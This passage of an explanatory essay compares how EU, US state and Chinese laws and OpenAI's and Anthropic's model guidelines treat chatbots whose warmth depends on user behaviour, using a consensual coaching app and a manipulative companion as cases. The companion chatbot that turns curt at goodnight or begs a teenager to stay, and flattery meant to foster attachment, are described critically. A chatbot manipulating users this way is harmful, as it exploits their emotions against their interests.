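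If disclosure removed the whole effect, the method would have depended on people not knowing about it, and the company should stop using it. But a method that still works after disclosure isn't necessarily acceptable, as the curt companion shows.

### What the law allows

Several laws now restrict how chatbots may influence people. None mentions contingent warmth, so the table shows how they would probably apply to three products: the coaching app that Adam set up himself, the same app for a 15-year-old, and the companion chatbot that turns curt when an adult says goodnight.

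| Law | Adam's coaching app | The same app at 15 | The curt companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Allowed | Probably allowed | Banned only if it does significant harm |
| California | Allowed | Allowed, with tight limits from July 2027 | No specific ban |
| Washington State, from January 2027 | Allowed | Allowed, unless the praise is meant to create attachment | No specific ban |
| Illinois's therapy law | Allowed if it isn't therapy | Allowed if it isn't therapy | Not covered |
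| China | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, in a special mode for minors | Probably banned |

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Adam's app meets none of these conditions if it does what he agreed to. The bans may not cover the companion either, because a few lost hours of sleep might not count as significant harm.

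The Act's preamble also states that the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as explicit consent. Properly delivered DBT would fit that description. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines, giving the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which it considers unlikely to cause significant harm. By that reasoning, the ban protects people much less than a consent requirement would, because an assistant could secretly use praise to get Adam up early as long as early rising did him no harm.

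California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, passed in October 2025. Early drafts would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The California Legislature called this a variable reinforcement schedule in its analysis. The clause at first covered only minors and later all users, but it isn't in the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). Late amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, according to a later analysis by the Legislature.

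The clause was aimed at designs that work like slot machines. But the coaching app's praise also becomes less predictable as it tapers off, so a strict reading could have stopped a company from fading out praise that a user no longer needed. Another part of the clause, against encouraging people to use a chatbot more, would have applied much better to the curt companion.

In September 2026 California added SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. The main duties begin in July 2027 and apply to users under 18. The text in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from:

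- praising or flattering a child out of proportion to the context
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- claiming that it is capable of emotion
- trying to treat the child's mental health, unless it is a regulated medical device

A 15-year-old could still use a coaching app that replied, "That's a clear request." The reply "I'm so proud of you!" would be risky. A full DBT chatbot would need approval as a medical device. Shaping would also be harder because the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is off by default, though a parent can turn it on. Without a record of what the teenager managed last week, the chatbot can't raise the standard.

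SB 1119 also brings back outside audits, with the first due by 2029 for existing products. The company pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and the lead auditor signs under penalty of perjury. The audits check whether the company follows the law's requirements, but they don't have to measure which behaviors its chatbot's warmth depends on.

Washington's law, as set out in Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), bans "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, including excessive praise designed to foster attachment and pretending to be lonely or hurt when a minor wants to leave. Oregon has similar rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Adults in Washington mainly get reminders every three hours during a long chat that the chatbot isn't human, according to Hunton's *Washington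 State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. So from January 2027, a companion chatbot that begs a 17-year-old to stay will break Washington law, but this rule won't apply once the user turns 18.

Illinois restricts AI therapy for people of all ages. Under a law passed in August 2025, licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as record-keeping, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. So putting a clinician in charge of a DBT chatbot would not make it legal. The law exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, which probably covers Adam's app if the company advertises it carefully. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to avoid both the word "therapy" and the clinical safeguards that should come with it.

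China's rules on human-like AI took effect on July 15, 2026, and protect adults as well as children. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes them article by article. Companies may not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly.

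The ban on excessive catering targets sycophancy, so a chatbot that doesn't praise every rant may be safer under these rules. But the rules also forbid companies from designing services to "control users' psychology", and a strict official could apply that to any deliberate shaping. Adam's app has a good defense, since he chose the goal and it sends him back to talk to his brother. The rules may not cover it at all, because they exempt learning services and anything else without continuing emotional interaction.

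The fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but officials can also shut down a service. Fines under the EU's narrower ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as an evolving document. The Model Spec tells models not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of the model's own, for example by psychological manipulation. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

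Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses people's reasoning. It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It treats Claude wanting to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about as a warning sign of manipulation. People may rely on Claude for emotional support if they would endorse that reliance on reflection, but Claude should care whether they have other support too.

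Both documents appear to allow contingent warmth that is openly agreed. The coaching app passes Anthropic's disclosure test because Adam knows what it is doing, although "I'm so proud of you!" might fail the requirement that emotional appeals be accurate. Both documents would rule out the curt companion. Anthropic's document also bars companies that build on Claude from using it to manipulate users against their own interests.

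These documents state the developers' aims, which training doesn't always achieve. The developers can also rewrite them. An auditor can still use them to compare what a company promised with what its model does.

Adam may not need a coaching company. He could tell an ordinary chatbot, "When I rant about my brother, be polite but brief. When I write a calm request, help me make it better." He would have chosen the goal, he would know why the tone changed, and he could delete the instruction at any time. But he would have no clinician to notice if he was getting worse, and nobody would ask his brother how things were going.
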